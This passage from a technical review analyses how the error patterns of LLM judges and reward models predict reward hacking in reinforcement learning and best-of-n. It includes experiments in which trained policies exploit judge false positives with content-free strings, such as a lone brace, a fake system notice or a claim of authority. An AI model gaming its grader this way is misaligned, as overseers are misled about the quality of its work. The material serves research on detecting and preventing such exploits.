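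$$q=p+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z P(z)\,(p_z-p)^2}$$

Here $P(z)$ is the share of examples in category $z$ and $p_z$ is the judge's error rate on that category. The second square root is the standard deviation of the error rate across categories, so the criterion is the average error plus a penalty for unevenness.

Suppose that 90% of the base policy's responses are ordinary solutions and 10% skip steps. One judge errs on 5% of each kind. Another errs on 1% of the ordinary solutions and 31% of those that skip steps, for an average of 4%. The standard deviation of its error rate across the two categories is 9 points. At $\delta=0.5$, its worst-case error is 10.4%, because the worst distribution raises the share of step-skipping solutions from 10% to 31%, while the first judge's stays at 5%. The second judge therefore ranks higher on average accuracy but lower under the category criterion.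 The listed-categories definition in the previous section is the limit in which all the probability may move to a single category.

When the prompts are fixed, a judge does badly if its errors are concentrated in a few categories of response, because the policy can move towards those categories, but does well if they are concentrated on a few prompts, because the policy cannot choose its prompts. The opposite holds when the categories are fixed. So when developers report errors by category, it matters whether the category describes the prompt (geometry problems, say) or the response.

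The category criterion can miss problems too, because it assumes that the policy never learns to prefer the judge's errors within a category and that the developer has drawn the categories well. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, training for the category worst case reduced the worst-case error but lowered average accuracy. On a letter-recognition dataset, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5% while the average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%.

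Worst-case and average accuracy can also rank judges differently when errors vary in size. The proof needs every error to count the same, which fails when a judge gives scores and the developer measures how far each score is from the gold score. Suppose one judge is off by 0.1 on every response, and another is right on 95% of responses and off by 1 on the rest. The second judge has the smaller average error, 0.05 against 0.1. But at a budget of 1 nat, its worst-case error is 0.56, while the first judge's is still 0.1 because its error is the same on every response.

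When errors are graded, the worst case measures how large the largest errors are, which the average misses. That makes it sensitive to mistakes in the gold labels, since one badly mislabelled response can look like the judge's worst failure. Hu and colleagues give a similar warning about outliers in regression. The size of an error is also an imperfect guide to the harm it does. The first judge's error of 0.1, for instance, could be the harmless constant offset described in the first section.

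### What an average error rate can guarantee

Hu and colleagues fixed the judge and looked for the worst distribution of examples, whereas Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, fixed the average error and looked for the worst judge that could have it. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the learned reward and the true one on a data distribution $P$, divided by the true reward's range. For right-or-wrong verdicts, this is the average error rate. They called $P$ *safe* for an error level $\varepsilon$ and a regret level $L$ if every reward with average error up to $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$. Regret is the policy's shortfall in true reward, scaled so that the best possible policy has 0 and the worst has 1.

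Their first results are encouraging. If $P$ gives every possible response some probability, a small enough $\varepsilon$ always makes it safe. The difficulty is how small. The sufficient level is proportional to $L$ and to the probability of the rarest response, and is at most

$$\varepsilon<\frac{L}{\sqrt2}\,\min_{x,y}P(x,y)$$

They showed that their bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and the developer will accept a regret of 0.1, the average error must be below about one in 14 million. Language models give most possible responses a far lower probability than one in a million.

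At realistic error levels, the results are negative. Suppose some policy with regret of at least $L$ writes only responses whose total probability under $P$ is below $\varepsilon$. Then $P$ is unsafe, because a reward can give those responses a very high score, be almost exactly right everywhere else, and still meet the error limit. The high-regret policy then maximizes this reward.

Choosing a better test distribution may not help. If there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies that have no responses in common, every distribution is unsafe, because none can put more than $\varepsilon$ probability on the responses of every one of these policies. At an average error of 5%, twenty such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could easily have that many, because it can phrase a harmful answer in many languages and styles, such as replacing each space with a cat emoji.

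A KL penalty does not remove the problem. A version of the result has been proved for reward models trained on preference pairs and policies trained with the penalty. If every prompt has some bad response that is unlikely enough under the base policy, a reward model can match the true preferences to within $\varepsilon$ on the base policy's responses and still produce a policy with regret of at least $L$. This is partly because a reward model's score has no upper limit, so a high enough score overcomes any fixed penalty. A judge whose scores lie between 0 and 1 is less dangerous in this respect, because the penalty then limits how much more probable any response can become (about 55 times in the first section's example). Without a KL penalty, capping the scores does not limit this increase.

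The results of Fluri and colleagues show what could happen, but give no probability that ordinary training would produce the harmful reward. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning usually does better than its worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. For a developer comparing two judges with 95% accuracy, the results show that this accuracy is not enough to certify either judge, but they do not help the developer choose between them.

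A guarantee is possible if it also takes account of how far the policy moves. In Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, the average measure is the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's score and the true reward over the base policy's responses. Let $\Delta_J$ be the policy's gain in judge score and $\Delta_G$ its gain in true reward, each relative to the base policy and in units of the standard deviation under the base policy. For any policy that writes only responses the base policy could write,

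$$\Delta_G\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_J-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\right]$$

The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is the same as the Pearson divergence above. To derive the bound, we rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtract $\rho$ times the true reward from the judge's score. The remainder is the part of the score that the true reward does not explain, and it has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to $\pi$ cannot raise the remainder's average by more than its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the judge's score must come from an increase in the true reward.

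With $\rho=0.8$, a policy that gains one standard deviation in judge score at $\chi^2=1$ must gain at least half a standard deviation in true reward. At $\chi^2=4$ the bound is −0.25, so the policy may have got worse. $\chi^2$ is always at least $e^{\text{KL}}-1$, which is 147 at a KL of 5 nats. With $\rho=0.8$, the judge's score would then have to rise by 7.3 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. If a judge gives verdicts of 1 or 0 and accepts half of the base policy's responses, its score can rise by at most one standard deviation, so the bound can't guarantee any improvement at the divergences of real runs. The correlation would also barely separate Judges A and B from the first section, which were both 87% accurate. Their correlations with the gold label are 0.74 and 0.73, which slightly favours A, even though A has the larger share of wrong answers among those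 it rewards.

The bound is more useful as a reason to penalize $\chi^2$ during training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and treated a larger one as the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from the base policy's 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty gave 16.94. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so nearly all of the benefit came from having some penalty.

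Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replaced the inequality with the exact worst case. They considered every true reward that has correlation $\rho$ with the judge's score under the base policy, and solved for the one that is least favourable to a given policy. In the units above, the smallest possible gain in true reward is

$$\Delta_G\ \ge\ \rho\,\Delta_J-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_J^2}$$

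For the policy with $\rho=0.8$, $\Delta_J=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, this gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. The policy has moved only in the direction that raises the judge's score, so it keeps the full correlated share of the gain, $\rho\Delta_J$. At $\chi^2=4$ the two bounds almost agree, at −0.24 and −0.25. Either bound is positive only when $\Delta_J$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so the newer one guarantees larger improvements but not for any additional policies.

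Both bounds fail if the policy writes responses that the base policy never would, because the correlation does not constrain the true reward of those responses. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still did this in some environments, partly because the network that estimates $\pi/\pi_0$ was undertrained. Training it longer reduced the problem. Another weakness is that they say no principled way of choosing $\rho$ exists yet. They used a grid search, which gave 0.4 for the language-model experiment.

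Their policies were trained to maximize worst-case return and did better on it than those of the earlier method. Like Hu and colleagues, these researchers also tried narrowing the worst case by adding structure, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This gave the best results when the worst case was restricted to rewards of that form, but the advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing during training.

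## Accuracy at the top of the judge's own scores

Training moves the policy only towards responses that the judge scores highly, whereas the least favourable policy of the previous section is not restricted in this way. The errors that matter most are therefore wrong responses that the judge ranks near the top. *Tail accuracy* is the share of right responses among the small fraction that the judge scores highest.

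### Each judge selects its own test set

With the KL penalty from the first section, the ideal policy for each prompt is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

For any policy $\pi$, the training objective (the average score minus the penalty) can be written in terms of $\pi_r$ as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ maximizes the objective.

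The judge's accuracy on this policy's responses is a weighted average over the base policy's responses, where each response has weight $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Average accuracy gives every response a weight of 1. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one that scores 0. Since the weights come from the judge's own scores, even if a developer tests two judges on the same held-out responses, their accuracy once training starts will depend on different weightings of the base policy's responses.

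Replacing each score with its rank $u$, the share of base-policy responses that score lower, makes judges easier to compare. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy then draws 63% of its responses from the judge's top tenth and has a KL divergence of 1.3 nats. With β = 0.01, it draws 63% from the top hundredth, at 3.6 nats. A real run only approximates this policy, because it stops after a limited number of steps and uses the same parameters for every prompt.

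### A rare error under best-of-n

In the first section's example, one kind of wrong response makes up 0.1% of the base policy's output, gets the judge's highest score and adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the judge's average error. Best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$, or 1% at $n=10$, 10% at $n=100$ and 63% at $n=1000$.

Best-of-n returns any kind of response at most $n$ times as often as the base policy writes it. A rare error therefore does little harm while $n$ is much smaller than one over its probability. Sriraman and Block (2026) give a related result in favour of average accuracy in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure a judge by how often it misorders two responses from the base policy, and prove that if this average error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen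 $n$ achieves an optimal win rate, meaning the chance of beating a fresh base-policy response. But a large $n$ still leads to reward hacking, so $n$ has to be tuned. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that judges with equal average loss on held-out pairs are equally robust under best-of-1000, whatever their size and amount of training data.

Tail accuracy shows when the average stops being enough. Let $a(q)$ be the share of right responses among the judge's top share $q$. In the example, if the judge's other high-scoring responses are right, $a(10\%)$ is 99%, $a(1\%)$ is 90% and $a(0.1\%)$ is zero. For $n\ge2$, the accuracy of best-of-n is a weighted average of these values:

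$$B_n=\int_0^1 n(n-1)\,q\,(1-q)^{n-2}\,a(q)\,dq$$

The average $q$ under these weights is $2/(n+1)$. Best-of-2 therefore mostly reflects the judge's accuracy on the two-thirds of responses it scores highest, best-of-100 on the top 2%, and best-of-1000 on the top 0.2%. For best-of-4, which resembles the four-response test of Malik and colleagues, the average $q$ is 40%. A developer who expects stronger optimization needs a smaller $q$, but then has less data for measuring accuracy, since only ten of every 1,000 held-out responses fall in the top 1%.

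### Misranking the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much the location of a judge's errors matters. They assume that the judge's score is a function of true quality, $r=f(r^*)$. They also assume that the true quality $r^*$ of the base policy's responses is uniform between 0 and 1, and that the judge's scores are too. Their Theorem 1 says that the KL divergence of the ideal policy then depends only on β, while its average true quality is

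$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of a response that the judge scores at $u$. Because quality is uniform, this average is also the policy's win rate against the base policy. The weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with $u$, so an error at the top of the ranking lowers the win rate far more than the same error at the bottom.

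Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared two patterns of error. A "top c% wrong" judge reverses the order of the best c% of responses, and a "worst c% wrong" judge reverses the order of the worst c%. Both rank the rest correctly. The table applies their formula to a judge that reverses the best 10% and a judge that reverses the worst 90%. These judges misorder a pair only if both responses fall in the reversed group, which happens for 1% of pairs with the first judge and 81% with the second.

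| | Perfect judge | Best 10% reversed | Worst 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 99% | 19% |
| Win rate at 0.15 nats | 66% | 66% | 45% |
| Win rate at 1.3 nats | 90% | 89% | 64% |
| Win rate at 2.0 nats | 95% | 92% | 84% |
| Win rate at 2.9 nats | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Win rate at 3.6 nats | 99% | 91% | 99% |

Somewhere between 2.0 and 2.9 nats, the judge with 19% ranking accuracy becomes the better reward. The other judge produces mild over-optimization, with a win rate that peaks at 92.5% and then falls towards 90%. If a judge reverses the ranking of the best half of responses, the win rate peaks at about 63% and falls back to 50%, where it started.

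Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that inaccuracy among high-quality responses is the main cause of over-optimization, and that ranking those responses correctly is enough to guide training. The second conclusion assumes that the judge's score is a function of true quality, so two equally bad responses always get the same score. A judge that ranks the best 10% of responses correctly then cannot score a bad response above them. Real judges violate this assumption. Some accept a lone colon but reject a page of nonsense, although both are equally worthless.

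The formula still holds without the assumption if we replace $f^{-1}(u)$ with the average true quality of the responses that the judge ranks at $u$. The result then depends on the quality of the responses that *the judge* ranks highest. A judge can rank all the truly good responses correctly and still place a worthless opener above them. Judge P in the second section did almost exactly this. Testing a judge only on excellent responses would miss this error.

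In the training experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing pairs of responses from a "good" model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a "great" one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or a diverse set of strong models. GPT-4.1-mini graded responses against the rubrics, and these grades were the reward for training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. The table gives the resulting win rates and the rubrics' accuracy on 1,000 pairs from the base policy and 1,000 from Qwen3-8B, with ties counted as errors.

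| Rubrics | Accuracy on base-policy pairs | Accuracy on stronger model's pairs | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 66.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

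The comparison of one good pair with one great pair supports the theory. The good pair gave higher accuracy on the base policy's responses and the great pair on the stronger model's. The great pair led to better policies in all three domains. In longer runs, policies trained on initial or once-refined rubrics also peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the diverse rubrics improved for much longer.

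But accuracy on the stronger model's responses ranks the diverse rubrics second, although training on them gave the best policies. Both accuracy columns order nine of the ten pairs of rubrics correctly, so this experiment doesn't show that either predicts training results better than the other. Neither column measures tail accuracy as defined above, because the response pairs were chosen by which model wrote them, not by the judge's scores.

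### Extreme scores

Ranks don't show how large a judge's scores are. A learned reward model's scores have no upper limit, so a few enormous errors can dominate their average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies judges whose score is $U=V+X$, the true quality $V$ plus an error $X$. The paper distinguishes heavy-tailed from light-tailed distributions. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as a power law, the chance of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. In a *light-tailed* one, such as the normal distribution, this chance falls at least as fast as some exponential.

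If the judge's scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, a KL limit does not limit the average score. For any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. The proof constructs it. Take a high threshold $t$ and let $p_t$ be the chance that a base-policy response scores above it. Raise that chance to $c/t$, keeping the proportions among these responses unchanged. The average score rises by about $c$ or more, and the cost is roughly

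$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,p_t}$$

Suppose $p_t=t^{-3}$ and $c=1$. At $t=1000$, the policy writes the extreme responses one time in a thousand instead of one time in a billion. This raises the average score by at least about one point, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the same gain requires only 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, $p_t=e^{-t}$, the divergence stays near one nat however high the threshold is.

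Nearly all of this policy's responses are the same as the base policy's, so if true quality is light-tailed, their average quality is no better than before, however high the score. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The result makes no assumption about how the error relates to true quality. It shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Strictly, it applies only to an unlimited set of responses, since any finite set has a highest score. This failure cannot occur with a judge whose scores lie between 0 and 1.

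Light-tailed errors give a better result, but only if they are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors and quality are both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the policy's true quality without limit. They prove a similar contrast for a policy that keeps only responses that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, light-tailed independent errors let quality grow without limit, while heavy-tailed ones leave it at the base policy's average.

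Light tails are not enough without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true quality $V$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge is exactly right when $V$ is outside the range −1 to 1, and inside it adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The judge is unbiased at every level of quality, but a score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from a mediocre response with a lucky error as from a response whose true quality is above 6. They state that the average quality of the selected responses tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because the better mediocre responses need a slightly smaller error to get a high score, but raising the threshold still doesn't select the excellent responses.

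This example may describe real judges better than the independent case does. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored highly. A policy that wrote the best of these 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the base policy and gain only about 0.02 points. Light-tailed, independent errors could not have caused the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are linked. Some responses with large errors may score highly because of features that make them worse.

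The independence assumption is nearly the opposite of the one in *Chasing the Tail*, where true quality completely determines the error. A judge that overrates length or a particular opening phrase satisfies neither assumption, because its errors depend on a feature only partly related to quality.

Heavy tails can still cause trouble if a developer rescales a judge's scores. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the absolute value of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the order of all responses, so ranking accuracy, tail accuracy and best-of-n results stay the same. But at the eighth power, scores of 1.9 and 2 become 170 and 256. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the rescaled scores using GRPO with a KL penalty, and used a larger reward model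 as the gold standard. The gold score rose and then collapsed while the training reward generally kept rising. The gold score was much more stable with a Rényi penalty, which grows faster than KL when the policy makes a few responses far more probable.

The experiment uses these powers as a stress test, because open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. It still shows that no measure based only on the order of responses, including tail accuracy, can fully describe a judge that gives graded rewards.

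### The start of the ROC curve

When the gold label is either right or wrong, tail accuracy is exactly related to the judge's *ROC curve*. This curve plots the judge's true-positive rate $T$, the share of right responses it accepts, against its false-positive rate $F$ at every score threshold. The AUC from the first section is the area under this curve. The strictest thresholds, where training ends up, are in the bottom-left corner.

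Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, studied best-of-n and rejection sampling, which draws responses until one scores above a threshold. Both depend only on the ROC curve and on the share $s$ of the base policy's responses that are right. Rejection sampling returns a right response with probability

$$\frac{s\,T}{s\,T+(1-s)\,F}$$

If the curve starts at the origin, then as the threshold rises, this approaches

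$$\frac{s\,T'(0)}{s\,T'(0)+(1-s)}$$

where $T'(0)$ is the curve's slope at zero false positives. Best-of-n approaches the same limit as $n$ grows. If some right responses score above every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and the limit is 100%.

Best-of-$n$ with a small $n$ measures a different part of the curve. Best-of-2 returns a right response with probability $s^2+2s(1-s)\,\text{AUC}$, which depends on the judge only through the AUC. In the table below, the base policy is right 40% of the time. Judge R gives its highest scores to the rare kind of response from the earlier example, and otherwise scores every right response above every wrong one. Judge S scores half of the right responses above everything else and ranks the rest at random.

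| | Judge R | Judge S |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 99.9% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-2 | 63.9% | 52% |
| Best-of-10 | 98.4% | 91.9% |
| Best-of-100 | 90.5% | 100% |
| Best-of-1000 | 36.8% | 100% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% |

Judge R does better in every measurement up to $n=10$. Dorner and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Suppose a judge's best-of-n accuracy has a limit below 100%. For any $n$ and any margin of error, two other judges match its accuracy within that margin for every number of draws up to $n$, but one has a limit of zero and the other a limit of 100%. Both are built by changing the original judge's scores only on a tiny share $\delta$ of the base policy's output and ranking those responses above all others. Best-of-n draws one of these responses with probability at most $n\delta$, so a small enough $\delta$ leaves the results up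 to $n$ almost unchanged.

If responses with higher judge scores are always at least as likely to be right as those with lower scores, the judge's ROC curve is concave. Dorner and colleagues proved that the best-of-$n$ accuracy of such a judge never falls as $n$ grows. With right-or-wrong gold labels, best-of-$n$ therefore over-optimizes only if responses near the top of the judge's ranking are less likely to be right than some below them. Concavity does not determine how far the accuracy will rise.

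They tested the theory on mathematics questions, with Qwen3 and Llama models as both policies and judges. For a few questions, they scored 1,000 responses, estimated each judge's ROC curve and accurately predicted the results of both methods. On one question, several judges had almost identical best-of-n accuracy up to $n=3$ but differed at larger $n$. Over the whole GSM8K test set of school mathematics problems, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed the same with few samples but clearly differed with more.

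These results don't require Zhang, Wang and colleagues' assumption that the score is a function of quality, or Kwa and colleagues' assumption of independence. An error can depend on any feature of the response, because the ROC curve reflects only how many right and wrong responses score above each threshold. However, the gold label must mark each response as right or wrong, and the theory treats each prompt separately. A single curve drawn from many prompts can look accurate even if the judge fails at the top of its scores on a few of them.

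Dorner and colleagues also connect the limit to reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 for responses above a threshold and 0 for the rest. As the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal policy becomes the base policy restricted to accepted responses, which is what rejection sampling produces. For Judges A and B from the first section, the ROC curve is a straight line from the origin to the judge's one operating point. Its slope is 0.90/0.15 = 6 for A and 0.75/0.05 = 15 for B, which gives the same limits as in the second section, 80% and 91%.

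Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same figures from *Youden's index* $J$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. When the policy may move far enough, their formula for the shortfall from perfect accuracy is

$$(1-s)\left(1-\frac{s\,J}{s_{\text{acc}}}\right)$$

where $s_{\text{acc}}$ is the share of the base policy's responses that the judge accepts. Youden's index alone slightly favours A, at 0.75 against 0.70. But A accepts 45% of responses and B only 33%, and the formula gives shortfalls of 20% and 9%. When the policy may move only a little, the limit on movement matters too, and in that regime a simple rule that keeps sampling until the judge accepts can exceed it.

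The link to reinforcement learning holds for the ideal policy, which keeps the accepted responses in their original proportions. A real run can concentrate on one kind of accepted response, correct or incorrect, and end up well above or below the limit. Gupta and Joshi cite the ROC limit as a reason to think fixed test sets understate how often a policy produces exploitable false positives, but note that no study has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

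## Which of a judge's errors a policy finds during training

Reinforcement learning amplifies only what the policy already writes, so a training run can end up concentrated on one kind of accepted response. A wrongly accepted response becomes more common if the policy samples it and the judge scores it above its group's average. A false positive that the policy never samples has no effect on training. A false positive also has no effect in a group where the judge accepts all eight responses, because every advantage in that group is zero. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore produce very different policies.

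### Errors that training ignores

Shang and colleagues worked out which errors attract probability in the simplified one-prompt model of training from the second section, with a finite set of responses and a very small learning rate. The policy gives each response $y$ a number called a logit, $\ell(y)$, and the response's probability is proportional to $e^{\ell(y)}$. If responses share no features, the logit changes at the rate

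$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the judge's score and $V$ is the policy's current average score. A response gains only while it scores above the average, and it gains in proportion to how often the policy already writes it.

In this model, the policy's average score never falls during training, so a response scored below the starting average keeps losing probability. An error that gives a response such a low score therefore does little harm, unless that response is the best one available, because training then suppresses the response it should find.

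Errors on very improbable responses also do little harm. The theorem behind the probability floor in the second section makes this exact. If the judge's errors all fall on a set of responses $Z$ and are at most $\Delta$ in size, the policies trained on the judge's reward and on the true one stay within $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$ (no set of responses differs in probability by more than $\epsilon$) whenever

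$$\pi_0(Z)\le\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector, and time is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With $\Delta=1$, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the condition holds if the set's starting probability is below one in 110,000 for $T=1$, or below one in 2.4 billion for $T=2$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so more common errors may still be harmless.

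Rare errors are more dangerous in real training than in the model. Under GRPO, a single false positive in a group of wrong answers gets a very large advantage, as the first section showed. Real responses also share features, so in the general form of the equation, raising the probability of one response also raises the logits of similar ones. A response the judge misgrades can therefore become more likely because training rewards a similar one.

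### Errors that slow learning or speed it up

The same equation shows that a judge can do harm even if it never scores a bad response highest. Suppose the policy writes the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 10% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.8. The mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, about nine times faster than the best response's, which grows at 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018. The policy moves almost entirely to the mediocre response and its average reward rises to nearly 0.8. The best response then has a tiny probability and only a small advantage, so the policy is slow to learn it. Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough.

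A judge that wrongly gives a mediocre response −1 prevents the policy from lingering on it, so this error is called *beneficial*. A judge that gives a middling score to a common bad response can keep the policy producing that response for a long time. Ranking accuracy counts the beneficial error as a mistake but can miss the harmful one, because the judge still ranks the bad response below the best one.

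They saw the effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the base policy, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward taught both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some exceptions the half-point reward succeeded and the stricter one failed, so starting probability is not the only factor.

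### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues tested whether a developer can predict, before training, which of a real judge's errors the policy will exploit. They studied 14 families of response that contain no solution, including a lone "{", random characters, the word "True", a fake system notice and a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each family they measured the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of 471 mathematics problems on which the judge accepts a fixed string from that family (for random characters, a fresh string for each problem). They also measured the *propensity*, which is the share of the starting policy's own responses that belong to the family. The product of the two is the *exposure*. Multiplying the exposure by the 256 responses in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded responses from that family per step.

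The base policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it to raise its propensity. They used 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by the strings. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated over three seeds so that every family had each share once. The researchers then sampled 4,000 responses per checkpoint on each set of problems to measure the propensities, and recorded the exposures before training.

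They ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each, with the judge as the only reward. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and three seeds. Another nine used three further judges on hard problems, and the last three were controls without seeded strings. For each family, they measured the share of test outputs that belonged to the family and were wrong but approved by the judge. They counted the family as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

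Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure ranked the first exploited family highest. It also gives each measure's AUC (the chance that it scores an exploited family above an unexploited one) over the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Measure | First exploited family ranked highest | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
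| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's average accuracy | – | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate alone does well on AUC because many of the strings rarely or never fool the judge, and training cannot exploit those. Exposure has a clearer advantage in predicting which of the remaining errors the policy finds first. In five of the 12 runs, the winner had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. Average accuracy gives every family the same score within a run, so it can only be used to compare runs. Its AUC comes from only four judges. The more accurate ones were no safer, but this doesn't show that accuracy is harmful.

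Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. The first exploited family had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses by then, and the starting step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted line gives a start at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 rewarded responses per step, and step 67 for an exposure of 4. In the 36 runs, the policy exploited no family with an exposure below 1.92. That threshold probably depends on the length of the run, because the same line gives a start at step 300, when training stopped, for an exposure of 0.94.

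The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned checkpoints, and seeding a quarter of the examples is unrealistic. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned six more checkpoints, each with two seeded families that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that ranking the families by exposure gave a different order from ranking them by false-positive rate or by propensity. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited family in all six runs. The table gives one run from each pair.

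| Judge | Seeded string | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure per step | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| | Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
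| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

In the first two runs, a developer looking for the judge's worst category would have picked the wrong string. In the third run, looking only at the policy would have been misleading.

### Patched errors and later takeovers

A developer who blocks the family of responses with a judge's highest false-positive rate may be blocking one the policy would never have exploited. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, each with a rule that rejected one family. In two of them, the rule blocked the family with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same family as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the family the policy had exploited, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy found another.

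Exposure predicted the new outcome correctly in three of the four runs. In the fourth, it favoured the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But this judge also accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses, so the notice scored barely above average and never became more common. This is the effect in Shang and colleagues' equation, where a response becomes more likely only to the extent that its score exceeds the average.

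The average acceptance rate also rises during training, and this changes which errors can grow. Once the winning string fills most of each group, the average approaches that string's own acceptance rate, so only a string that the judge accepts more often, and that the policy still writes, can gain. In four two-family runs, the family with the lower false-positive rate won at first. In three of them, the other family later overtook it and had replaced it by step 300. In the fourth, the policy had stopped writing the other string, so the first winner stayed. Exposure at the start therefore predicts the first exploited error, while the false-positive rate matters more for later ones.

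### Hard and easy prompts

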